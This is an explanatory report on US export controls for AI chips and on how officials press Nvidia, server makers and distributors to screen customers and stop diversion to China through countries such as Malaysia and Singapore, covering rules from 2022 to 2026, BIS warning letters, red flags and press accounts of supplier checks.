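# Government pressure on AI chip suppliers to stop diversion through third countries

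## How AI chips reach foreign buyers and what US export rules forbid

AI chips are processors designed to train and run artificial intelligence models. The best known come from the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful of them to China, but some reach Chinese buyers without one, through companies in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. This is usually called diversion, which means sending a controlled chip to a buyer or country other than the declared one, without the licence the real sale required.

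US officials prosecute people for diversion, and they have also pressed suppliers to screen their customers and hold back doubtful shipments. "Suppliers" here means every firm that sells the chips: chipmakers, server makers, distributors and resellers. Officials have often applied this pressure by letter or request, and in November 2026 they turned part of it into a licence rule. A supplier can do more about diversion if it can see further down the chain of buyers. The rules changed several times in four years, so whether a deal broke the law depends on its date.

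### From the chip designer to the data centre

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Foundries such as TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea produce its silicon wafers, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble, test and package its products, according to the *Business* section of the annual report Nvidia filed in February 2026. Data centres have little use for bare chips, so the chips usually go next to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which mounts several in one machine with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment.

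The biggest cloud companies can buy directly from Nvidia or a server maker. A smaller customer, such as a new data-centre company in Malaysia, may buy from a distributor, which buys machines in bulk, or from a local reseller that buys from the distributor.

Each seller in this chain deals directly only with the next buyer. Nvidia knows which server maker placed an order. The server maker knows which distributor or end customer ordered the finished machines and where to deliver them. The distributor knows the reseller, the reseller knows the company that has promised to install the machines, and the data-centre operator knows who rents them once they are running. A supplier depends on others for information about anyone further along the chain, through a purchase order that names the final customer, a signed statement about the intended use, and perhaps a site visit. A dishonest reseller near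 the end of the chain can produce all the paperwork the firms above it ask for.

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in the same annual report, separates direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through them. In the year to 25 January 2026, two direct customers accounted for 36 per cent of Nvidia's $215.9 billion in revenue. The note also divides revenue by the country where the customer has its headquarters, but Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere else. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion. Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of the data-centre revenue from these customers was for end customers based in the United States and Europe, and gives no breakdown of the rest.

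Nvidia often knows a large project by name even when it sells the chips through another company, because its engineers help cloud companies and other large users design their installations, often alongside the firm assembling the system. It is less likely to know who is using a few dozen servers bought through a reseller.

### Why US law applies to a chip abroad

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of commercial goods that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The EAR cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. For a controlled item, any of these may need a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS announces in advance whether it will review applications with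 a presumption of approval, case by case on their facts, or with a presumption of denial, under which it normally refuses but may make exceptions.

A server exported from California stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes next. Chips made in Taiwan that never enter the United States can also be covered, through the foreign direct product rules, which extend the EAR to foreign-made goods whose makers used specified American technology, software or equipment. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), the US claims authority over a sale only if the product meets one set of criteria and its destination, use or user meets another. In the 2023 rule, BIS (2023) told foundries, as a rule of thumb, that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory very probably meets the product criteria.

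A reseller in Singapore needs a US licence to ship an Nvidia AI server to a buyer in Shenzhen, even if neither company has ever dealt with anyone in the United States. The reseller may also need a licence to transfer the server to another company in Singapore if that company belongs to a Chinese group.

### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

The US first restricted Nvidia's AI chips in August 2022, when, according to Nvidia, the government announced licence requirements for sending its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. A general rule followed on 7 October, requiring licences to send advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, to China and Macau. BIS said the rule was meant to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance work, and named AI models trained on such chips as one means of advancing them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on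 Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a law firm's summary, also notes a warning that the US might tighten restrictions on companies in third countries whose governments prevented American end-use checks, in which officials visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be.

BIS received 43 responsive comments on the October 2022 rule. One commenter wrote that firms without specialist knowledge would either unknowingly break it or "over-comply", turning down lawful business to be safe. BIS disagreed that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it later simplified the text. The concern about over-compliance extends beyond the rule's wording, because a supplier that would rather lose a lawful sale than risk an unlawful one will also listen to an informal request.

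The 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November of that year, replaced a performance test that had let through chips still useful for training advanced AI. The new measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. The strictest category starts at 4,800, or at 1,600 for a chip with high enough performance per unit of area. The new thresholds covered the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to stay within the 2022 limits.

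The rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and the rule covered three of them, except for some close partners: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam were all covered. BIS cited the risk of diversion to China, and said it would generally presume approval for destinations outside D:5 and Macau. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia are in none of the three groups, so until November 2026 a supplier could ship advanced AI chips to an ordinary local company in any of these four countries without asking BIS.

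The 2023 rule was stricter with local companies that had Chinese owners. It required a licence, with a presumption of denial, for any buyer, wherever located, if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. If a data-centre firm in Malaysia belonged to a holding company in Singapore, which in turn belonged to a technology group in Hangzhou, the rule treated the Malaysian firm as Chinese. BIS explained that without this provision Chinese companies could set up servers in other countries and go on training AI models there.

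Under BIS's 2023 wording, the requirement applied when the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were for such a company. In the EAR, this means actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability, and it includes wilful avoidance of the facts, so a seller can't protect itself by declining to ask. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026), a law firm's advice to exporters, says they must consider the end user's headquarters and ultimate parent, not just its location or the immediate customer. This is hard for a chipmaker or server maker to find out, because the company whose ownership matters may be three or four sales away.

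In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a far broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send data-centre chips almost anywhere and sorted the world into three tiers, with most countries in the middle one. It also covered the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS never enforced it but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

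The Diffusion Rule moved the ultimate-parent requirement for the most powerful chips from one part of the EAR to another, and some exporters wondered whether the promise not to enforce the new rule also covered this older requirement. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the requirement dated from November 2023 and still applied. How this affects sales made during the intervening year is in dispute.

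Meanwhile, the US both tightened and loosened its limits on chip exports to China itself. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip it had been selling in China. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion that quarter before the notice arrived, another $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments.

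Then on 15 January 2026, BIS relaxed its treatment of some stronger chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The rule caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number its maker ships to US customers. It also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples on US soil before export, and the Chinese recipient to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

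The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports from third countries and sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. Since January 2026, a Chinese company has therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing than for the same chips at its Malaysian subsidiary. This makes sense if the aim is to keep the trade where American officials can count and inspect the goods.

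### Four ways for a Chinese company to obtain computing power

A Chinese company reported to be "using Nvidia chips" may have bought them under licence, obtained them through smugglers, used them in a subsidiary's data centre abroad or rented them. The law has treated these very differently. The table shows the rules for chips above the control thresholds, using Malaysia as the example of a third country.

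| Route | October 2022 to 16 November 2023 | From 17 November 2023 | From 15 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase for use in China | Licence needed | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, case-by-case review for H200-class chips exported from the US |
| Smuggling into China | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Purchase by a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | No licence needed | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
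| Remote use of a non-Chinese owner's chips in Malaysia | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed until 19 November 2026 |

Licensed purchase is the simplest of the four routes, but Chinese companies have also bought chips lawfully without a licence. They could buy A100s this way before August 2022, H800s for much of 2023 and H20s until April 2025. The 2023 rule also let exporters send some less powerful chips to China if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days. Finding Nvidia hardware in a Chinese server room therefore doesn't prove an offence. An investigator also needs to know the model and, for several models, the date of purchase. Washington has licensed some H20 and H200 sales since April 2025, though only for small amounts by early 2026.

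The first sale in a smuggling operation often looks lawful and may be. In 2024, for example, an American server maker needed no licence to sell H100 machines to a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners. If the buyer then re-exported the machines to Shenzhen without a licence, it broke US law. Whether the server maker also broke the law depends on what it knew, or avoided knowing, when it shipped the machines.

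Before 17 November 2023, a Chinese group could openly order H100s for a subsidiary's data centre in Malaysia, unless BIS had put the buyer on its Entity List, the list of companies to which suppliers may not sell specified goods without a licence. After that date, the same order needed a licence that BIS presumed it would refuse. A local reseller that hands the chips to the subsidiary without a licence also breaches the rules, because they cover transfers within a country. In this kind of diversion, the servers can stay at the location given in the shipping papers and never enter China, with only the owner's identity hidden.

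Remote access is the route that people most often mistake for smuggling. A company in China rents time on chips in a data centre abroad and uses them over a network, while the chips stay where they are. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The ultimate-parent requirement of 2023 did not change this for data centres whose owners it did not cover. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia could no longer buy a thousand H100s without a licence, but the group could still rent a thousand from a Malaysian or American operator nearby and train much the same model.

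BIS closed most of that gap on 19 November 2026 by requiring licences for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said the rule brings remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. The rule also includes statements about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements. Another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls these statements "significant but contestable".

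## Official documents: the letters and requests BIS sends to suppliers

Until November 2026, a supplier could sell AI servers to an ordinary Malaysian company without applying to BIS, but BIS could still write to the supplier about the customer. Most of these letters are private, but in July 2024 BIS published a short guide to the kinds it sends and what it expects of recipients. The guide is mainly about Russia, because BIS developed this way of working with suppliers while trying to keep electronics much more ordinary than AI servers out of Russian weapons.

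### Letters about Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American components kept turning up in Russian missiles and drones, and many had passed through companies in third countries. BIS put hundreds of parties on its Entity List in under two years, according to Matthew Axelrod (2024), then its head of export enforcement, in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement*. In 2023, BIS also used customs data to identify foreign customers that were still shipping microelectronics to Russia, and sent their American suppliers "red flag" letters naming them.

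BIS also encouraged the suppliers to buy commercial datasets of Russian imports and check their customers against them, according to WTTL's *BIS Enforcement Chief Rolls Out New Actions*. In early 2024 it started sending out the data itself, writing to more than 20 American companies over several weeks. Each letter listed more than 600 foreign parties that had continued selling to Russia. The trade newspaper Export Compliance Daily later obtained the list, which had nearly 700 names from China, Turkey, India and elsewhere, according to its article *BIS List Shows Companies Suspected of Shipping Controlled Items to Russia* (2024).

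BIS could have put all these companies on the Entity List, which would have bound every exporter. Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of BIS, said it hadn't because there were "so many, and they'll just change their name anyway", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS, Treasury, State Warn CEOs About Chip Shipments Ending Up in Russia* (2024). BIS publicly listed at least 29 of them in August 2024, a few months after the private warning, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds Over 100 to Entity List, Including Chinese Suppliers* (2024).

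### When a seller has to ask questions

The letters have force because the EAR already expect a seller to look into red flags, meaning signs that a sale may end in a breach. Under *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller that sees a red flag has to inquire about how the item will be used, who will use it and where it will go. A seller that has seen nothing suspicious may rely on what the customer tells it and has no general duty to check.

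BIS's examples of red flags include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer that turns down routine installation, and an order with a freight company as its final destination. BIS also says sellers should be wary if they can't tell who will finally own or use the goods, particularly products for which sellers normally know this, such as advanced computing items. An order for AI servers from a reseller that won't identify its customer therefore raises a red flag even if everything else looks normal.

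A company can't escape the duty by avoiding information. BIS warns companies not to tell sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods are going, and would usually treat such a policy as making a violation worse. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so the company may be liable if a salesperson hears about a buyer in Shenzhen and doesn't report it.

After inquiring, the seller reviews all the information again. It may ship if it can explain the red flag. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application. If it ships anyway, BIS may later say the seller had "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable.

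A seller may have no reason to doubt a reseller's signed statement. Once BIS sends the seller a letter about that reseller, the statement is no longer enough.

### Four ways BIS warns a supplier

The "supplier list" letter is the mildest of the four tools. BIS sends one when it learns of foreign companies that are not on its public lists but have supplied, or helped to supply, destinations or users of concern, even if the recipient has never dealt with them. BIS (2024) asks the recipient to examine any transaction with a company named in the letter for red flags and resolve them before going ahead. BIS usually encloses advice on what to look for. It attaches no particular penalty to ignoring the list, but the law firm WilmerHale considers the letter a kind of red flag in itself, since the recipient now has to ask about companies it might not otherwise have asked about.

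The early-2024 letters about Russia belong in this category. Officials, journalists and lawyers called them "red flag" letters at the time, and many still do, although BIS now uses that name for a stronger kind of letter. A recipient needs to check which kind it has, because BIS expects different things from recipients of each.

In a Project Guardian request, BIS asks a company to watch for a particular party, or for inquiries about a particular product. It asks the company to refuse, or at least suspend, any such order or inquiry and call the local Export Enforcement office. This is more abrupt than the other warnings because BIS asks the supplier to stop before learning why.

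BIS sends a supplier a "red flag" letter when a customer may have unlawfully re-exported or transferred the same type of item that the supplier previously sold it. BIS considers that this history creates "a high probability that an export violation may occur", which is very close to the wording of the EAR's definition of knowledge. The supplier should investigate and resolve the problem before filling another order. BIS also treats a Project Guardian request as notice of a red flag that the supplier must resolve.

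Only the "is informed" letter creates a licence requirement. BIS uses it to specify which goods or activities now need a licence, how to apply and how it will review applications. A recipient that ships without the licence violates the EAR and faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for breaking a published rule.

BIS has used such letters for various purposes, but WilmerHale points to a September 2022 amendment that matters for diversion. The amendment lets BIS require a licence for sales of specified goods to a named party if it has reasonable cause to believe that the party is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A high risk of diversion is one of the grounds. For example, BIS could require one distributor to apply for a licence to sell to a reseller in Malaysia, while other distributors could keep selling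 to that reseller without one, provided they had no knowledge of a violation.

### Why a request is hard to refuse

Of these tools, only the "is informed" letter forbids a sale. The others change what the supplier knows, which matters because the EAR's General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from proceeding with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with the goods. BIS can infer knowledge from a company's conscious disregard of facts. WilmerHale expects companies that have received any of the letters to find it hard to show that they lacked knowledge. The law blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement makes a similar argument about the 2024 supplier lists, saying they arguably put their recipients on notice that diversion was highly probable.

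An unresolved red flag is not an offence. If the servers go to Malaysia and stay there with a lawful user, there may be no violation for the supplier to have known about. But the supplier has to decide whether to ship before it can find that out. If it ships without a licence while a red flag from a letter or a Project Guardian request remains unresolved, BIS will treat this as an aggravating factor in any later enforcement case. If it volunteers information in response to a Project Guardian request, BIS will count that in its favour even in an unrelated case, and a company that ships thousands of products to dozens of countries may well need such credit one day.

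WilmerHale calls these "grey area" restrictions, because suppliers face obligations that are not in the regulations and that their competitors may not share. In the press release accompanying the guidance (BIS, 2024), Axelrod described the letters as a service that helped exporters "to better screen their customers". He had a point, since companies had asked BIS for more information about Russian front companies before it sent the lists. The lists give a law-abiding supplier names it could hardly have found on its own, but the supplier can no longer claim in its defence that it didn't know them.

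### The red flags for AI chips

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and published its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). With the rule's licence requirements set aside, BIS asked suppliers to do more of the checking themselves. The guidance lists 11 red flags, which the table groups by what a supplier would examine.

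| Subject | BIS's red flags |
|---|---|
| Purchase history | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or received some but has had far more since |
| Address | A residential address, with an order too large for personal use; an address shared with, or similar to, that of a party on a US restricted list; a law office, virtual office or shipping company given as the end user's premises |
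| Public presence | Little or no trace online, or suspicious differences between the English and other versions of the company's website |
| Destination and ownership | An unknown installation address; a headquarters or ultimate parent that the supplier can't establish or the customer won't disclose; a purchaser in a country where the chips already need a licence |
| Consignee | A freight forwarder, bank, mail centre or similar business with no obvious need for large numbers of AI chips |
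| Data centre | An operator that can't or won't affirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers; a cloud provider that can't or won't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China |

A company that started buying AI chips after the controls began in October 2022 may exist to get around them, but many honest companies also started buying then. Demand has grown so much since 2022 that a data-centre company is quite likely to be either a new buyer or an old one buying far more. Suppliers can use the purchase-history flags to decide which customers to question, but the flags are poor grounds for refusing a sale.

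The data-centre checks are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because a building with enough electricity and cooling for hundreds of AI servers costs far more than a website. BIS asks suppliers to get a written statement from the data centre that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the site can run the equipment. It also recommends a visit by the supplier or an independent auditor. BIS says sites with at least 10 megawatts of capacity deserve extra scrutiny because they could give Chinese companies access to enough chips to train AI models.

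BIS suggests asking a new customer for its business licence and checking when it was incorporated. A customer that intends to resell should give the next buyer's name and address, and promise both to follow the EAR and to pass the same obligations on to its own customers. These requests are meant to cover buyers the chipmaker never meets, though each answer still comes from a company that could lose a sale over it. BIS adds that a customer's refusal to make one of these promises may be a red flag.

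The guidance also put pressure on data centres over renting chips to Chinese companies, which was still mostly legal. BIS made it a red flag if a cloud provider could not rule out Chinese users. It warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew a provider would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

BIS set a lower threshold for acting against the data centres themselves. It said it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that *could* support such uses, even if the company had not violated the EAR. An operator with Chinese customers could therefore lose its supply of American chips, a serious threat to a business that depends on Nvidia's next generation of hardware.

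This guidance describes the signs of a suspicious customer and leaves suppliers to recognise one. Unlike the letters about Russia, it does not name companies. If BIS already suspects a particular reseller, it has to tell suppliers another way, such as through a red flag letter.

### An invented case: a letter about a Malaysian reseller

Suppose that in March 2026 an American distributor has an order from a reseller in Kuala Lumpur for 40 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips. A sale to an ordinary Malaysian company needs no licence at that date, and the reseller has signed a statement naming a local data centre as the user. When the servers are ready to ship, BIS sends the distributor a red flag letter warning that the reseller may have re-exported, without a licence, servers of the same type that it bought from the distributor in 2025.

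The distributor holds the order and gives the letter to a senior compliance officer. It also tells its support engineers about it, because BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance applies to repairs and upgrades as well as sales. If the reseller asks for help with a server that may have been exported without a required licence, the distributor has to resolve that doubt before sending anyone to fix it.

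Next, the distributor goes back to the reseller. BIS expects "affirmative information" that a customer with this history has stopped making unlawful re-exports, so another signed promise won't help much. The distributor asks where the 2025 servers are now, and requests serial numbers and a visit as proof. For the new order, it asks which company will own the 40 servers and who owns that company, whether the data centre has the power and cooling for 320 chips, and whether anyone headquartered in China will rent them.

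The distributor needs to be particularly careful about ownership. If the end user's ultimate parent is in China, the sale already needed a licence before BIS sent any letter. After BIS restated this requirement in May 2026, Hogan Lovells advised exporters in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that BIS could enforce it on a strict liability basis, without having to show that the seller knew about the Chinese parent. A distributor could therefore be liable even if it made every reasonable inquiry and got the wrong answer.

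Suppose the reseller has invoices showing that the shipment that worried BIS was a batch of faulty machines going to Taiwan for repair. An auditor finds the remaining 2025 servers running in a data centre in Johor. The new customer is Malaysian-owned, and its site is ready. The distributor can reasonably decide that it has resolved the red flag, and ship.

The distributor should keep the invoices, the auditor's report and the ownership documents, along with a detailed record of how it checked each point and why the compliance officer accepted the evidence. If the 40 servers are found in Shenzhen a year later, this file will be the distributor's main evidence that it did not ignore warning signs.

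If the reseller refuses to say where the 2025 servers are, or the data centre has never heard of the order, the distributor should cancel the sale. The decision is harder if the reseller gives only a partial explanation, for example if it can account for most of the earlier servers but says it sold the last six to a company that has since closed. The distributor could then apply for a licence, although a sale to a Malaysian-owned company would not normally need one, and let BIS decide based on all the facts.

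Cancelling the sale is usually the distributor's easiest choice. It loses one sale, but it doesn't have to pay an auditor or leave expensive servers in a warehouse while BIS considers an application. If other customers are waiting for the same machines, it may not lose much money. It could therefore sensibly drop a reseller even if it believes the reseller is probably honest. This lets BIS stop sales without prohibiting them, and some of those sales will have been lawful.

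From 19 November 2026, the distributor would need a licence for this order even without a letter, because BIS requires one for AI chips going to Malaysia unless the receiving company's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States.

### Nvidia's H20 notice and a second letter

On 9 April 2025, Nvidia received a notice about the H20 that was in practice an "is informed" requirement, since it applied to Nvidia immediately and without a published rule. The notice concerned direct sales to China, not resellers in third countries, but it is an unusually clear example of what such a notice can do.

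Nvidia disclosed the notice six days later, after officials had told it that the requirement would last indefinitely. Until then, some of its biggest Chinese customers still expected deliveries by the end of the year, and even its sales team in China appeared not to know about the notice, sources told Reuters (*Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark*, The Sun Malaysia). They said Nvidia had taken $18 billion in H20 orders since the start of the year. Nvidia's shares fell 6 per cent in after-hours trading after the announcement.

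The public learned about the requirement because Nvidia disclosed it to investors, along with a warning of up to $5.5 billion in charges. A private distributor that received the same kind of notice about a few million dollars' worth of servers might never disclose it.

Another letter to Nvidia came to light through a company official's remark. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences for AI chips. The official said this changed nothing for Nvidia and that the Commerce Department had already "clearly imposed a license requirement" on it in a letter, according to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). The letter concerned third countries, but the official gave no date for it, and nobody appears to have published it.

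If the letter to Nvidia was an "is informed" letter, it bound only Nvidia. Server makers and distributors selling Nvidia chips would have had only the published regulations to go by, in a year when some exporters were unsure what BIS was still enforcing. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through their foreign subsidiaries, "very likely at scale". Both Nvidia and McGuire could be right if the chips reached those subsidiaries through sellers that had no such letter. Checking this would require knowing which companies received letters.

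### How little is public

Members of Congress have had to ask BIS for the letters it sends to companies. On 17 July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees BIS, requested every "is informed" letter, advisory opinion or other written communication that BIS had sent any company since 13 May 2025 about whether the company needed a licence to sell AI chips to Chinese-owned firms. Her letter, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), gave BIS until 7 August and cited a law that requires the Commerce Department to hand over such information when the committee's chair or senior minority member asks for it.

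BIS has been just as guarded about its letters concerning Russia. A spokesperson would not explain why the agency had kept its list of nearly 700 suppliers private, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks*. BIS instead recommended that exporters use a website run by the Open-Source Centre, a British non-governmental organisation, which names many of the same companies. WilmerHale knew of no earlier case of BIS telling exporters to screen customers against a non-governmental organisation's list, and noted that the Centre itself warns that its data might contain errors.

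BIS's private list had errors too, or at least disputed entries. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS later removed several companies, one of them after it said BIS had listed it by mistake. That company had somehow found out it was on the list, but others may have lost American suppliers without learning why.

No official count of the AI chip letters is public, and there is no leaked list to compare with the Russian one. The letters' effect is also hard to measure, because a supplier that quietly turns down an order may leave no shipment to trace and no court case to read. In June 2024, Estevez described the results of a related effort, in which three US departments had warned the heads of five American companies that their chips were reaching Russia. He said the companies' response was "very good" and that they had dropped resellers that matched the trade data. He did not say whether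 those resellers had found another supplier.

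## Press reports: suppliers asked to check customers and hold back sales

Most of BIS's letters are private, so the public knows about its dealings with AI chip suppliers mainly from journalists, who usually rely on unnamed sources. In 2024, the Commerce Department reportedly asked Nvidia to find out how its chips were reaching China. In 2026, Nvidia reportedly dropped more than half of its approved Asian buyers after pressure from Washington. Each story began with one newsroom and a handful of unnamed people, but many outlets repeated it, which makes it look better supported than it is.

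### The spot checks of 2024

In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that the Commerce Department had recently asked Nvidia to look into how its products had ended up in China over the past year. It cited one person close to the department, according to a Reuters summary carried by ThePrint, *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China*.

As reported, the request had no legal force. It did not require Nvidia to apply for a licence, and reporters mentioned no penalty for refusing. Nvidia still had a good reason to cooperate, because the same department decides on its licence applications.

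Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia could not answer the question from its own sales records, so it asked the server makers Dell and Supermicro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought.

Some customers reportedly knew how to pass such a check. A person close to Supermicro told The Information that these customers copied the serial numbers of servers they had bought and attached them to other machines. In some cases, smugglers also changed the serial number in a server's operating system, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia Looking Into How Its Chips Ended Up In China*. An inspector who compared the label and the software with the sales record would find a match even if the original server was in Shenzhen. They would have to examine the hardware itself to have a chance of noticing the swap.

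Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that Supermicro's recent inspections had not caught them. Their accounts help establish that the inspections took place, since people on both sides described them. They don't show how often the inspections failed, because a smuggler who had been caught would be less likely to talk to a reporter. The evidence for the government's request is weaker because it comes from one person.

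In their replies, the companies neither confirmed nor denied the request. Nvidia said grey-market resales "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit", and Dell said it might stop working with a partner that broke the rules, according to Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up*. Supermicro said it investigated when it learned of unlicensed exports by others. The Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters. None of them appears to have published what the checks found, so outsiders can't tell how many servers were missing or whether Dell inspected anyone.

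Asia Financial links the request to an earlier Reuters investigation, which found that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained restricted chips in Supermicro and Dell servers. That would explain why Nvidia turned to those two companies, but the website seems to have inferred the connection itself.

### Nvidia's list of approved buyers

On 13 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of Asian companies that could buy its AI chips. More than half of its previous customers had failed the first review and lost their approval. Many of them were neoclouds, young companies that rent out AI computing power. They could reapply after making changes. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters account in The Standard, *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*.

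Over the previous few months, Nvidia had tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Its staff visited data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users. These checks went further than the ones in 2024, when Nvidia wanted to know whether customers still had their servers. A customer secretly owned by a Chinese group could have passed the 2024 checks if every machine was running at the declared address. Verifying contracts and interviewing users gives Nvidia some chance of finding out who is paying for the machines and who is using them.

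The reports are less clear about what the government asked for. The Financial Times wrote of pressure from Washington and said the Commerce Department was providing "oversight and political backing", but officials could have provided both for a list that Nvidia had decided to make on its own. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* says the company keeps its register "at the request of a government", but cites no source for a request other than the Financial Times report.

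No published rule required Nvidia to keep such a list, although BIS had reminded exporters on 31 May that they needed licences to supply Chinese-owned buyers. Nobody has published how many of the excluded companies were Chinese-owned and how many were local neoclouds that Nvidia could lawfully supply, so it's hard to say how far the list went beyond what the law required.

BIS's reminder in May had left suppliers to work out the checks for themselves. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, criticised the agency for not requiring chip producers to ensure their orders didn't go to Chinese subsidiaries in third countries. Nvidia's list partly filled this gap, but a company can relax its own checks at any time. The checks may have started before the reminder, since the Financial Times said Nvidia had been stepping them up for months.

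Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department responded to Reuters outside business hours. *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026) and other trade press articles retold the story from the same three sources. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times did not say how many companies remained on the list.

If Nvidia mainly removed small neoclouds, cutting half its customers in the region could have affected a much smaller share of its chip sales there. It is also unclear from the published accounts how the list binds the server makers and distributors that supply many smaller buyers. An excluded company might still find a reseller with servers in stock.

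### Delaying shipments to a whole region

Checking individual customers is different from holding back sales to a whole region. The best-known slowdown in sales to a region before November 2026 was in the Middle East, where officials used the licensing system and did not need to ask suppliers to act.

The pressure began with a licence requirement for individual companies. In 2023, Nvidia disclosed in a filing that it would need licences to sell its flagship chips to some Middle Eastern countries. Nellis reports in *U.S. denies blocking chip sales to Middle East* that the US government denied blocking sales to the region, and that the Commerce Department would not comment on whether it had imposed new requirements on particular companies. That October, BIS announced a rule that extended the requirement to every exporter selling to much of the region.

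Over several weeks in 2024, officials delayed or did not answer licence applications for large shipments, according to a Bloomberg report carried by AJOT, a transport trade journal. One of Bloomberg's sources said the affected customers were in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Suppliers could not legally ship while they waited for an answer. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras, the four chipmakers Bloomberg named, declined to comment.

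Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Washington wanted time to develop a strategy for advanced chips abroad, including who would manage and secure the data centres. One concern was that Chinese companies would use the chips there. The Commerce Department did not say whether it was slowing the licences, only that it reviewed applications for such technology with "extensive due diligence". Officials had not decided what counted as a large shipment, so a supplier could not know whether the review would affect its order.

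BIS later offered data centres a way to avoid some of the wait for licences. Suppliers could ship under a general authorisation, without a licence for each delivery, if the data centre's operator passed a review, allowed on-site inspections and met new reporting requirements, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET also noted a Bloomberg report that the Biden administration was considering caps on chip exports to particular countries, with a focus on the Persian Gulf. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia, according to S&P Global (2025).

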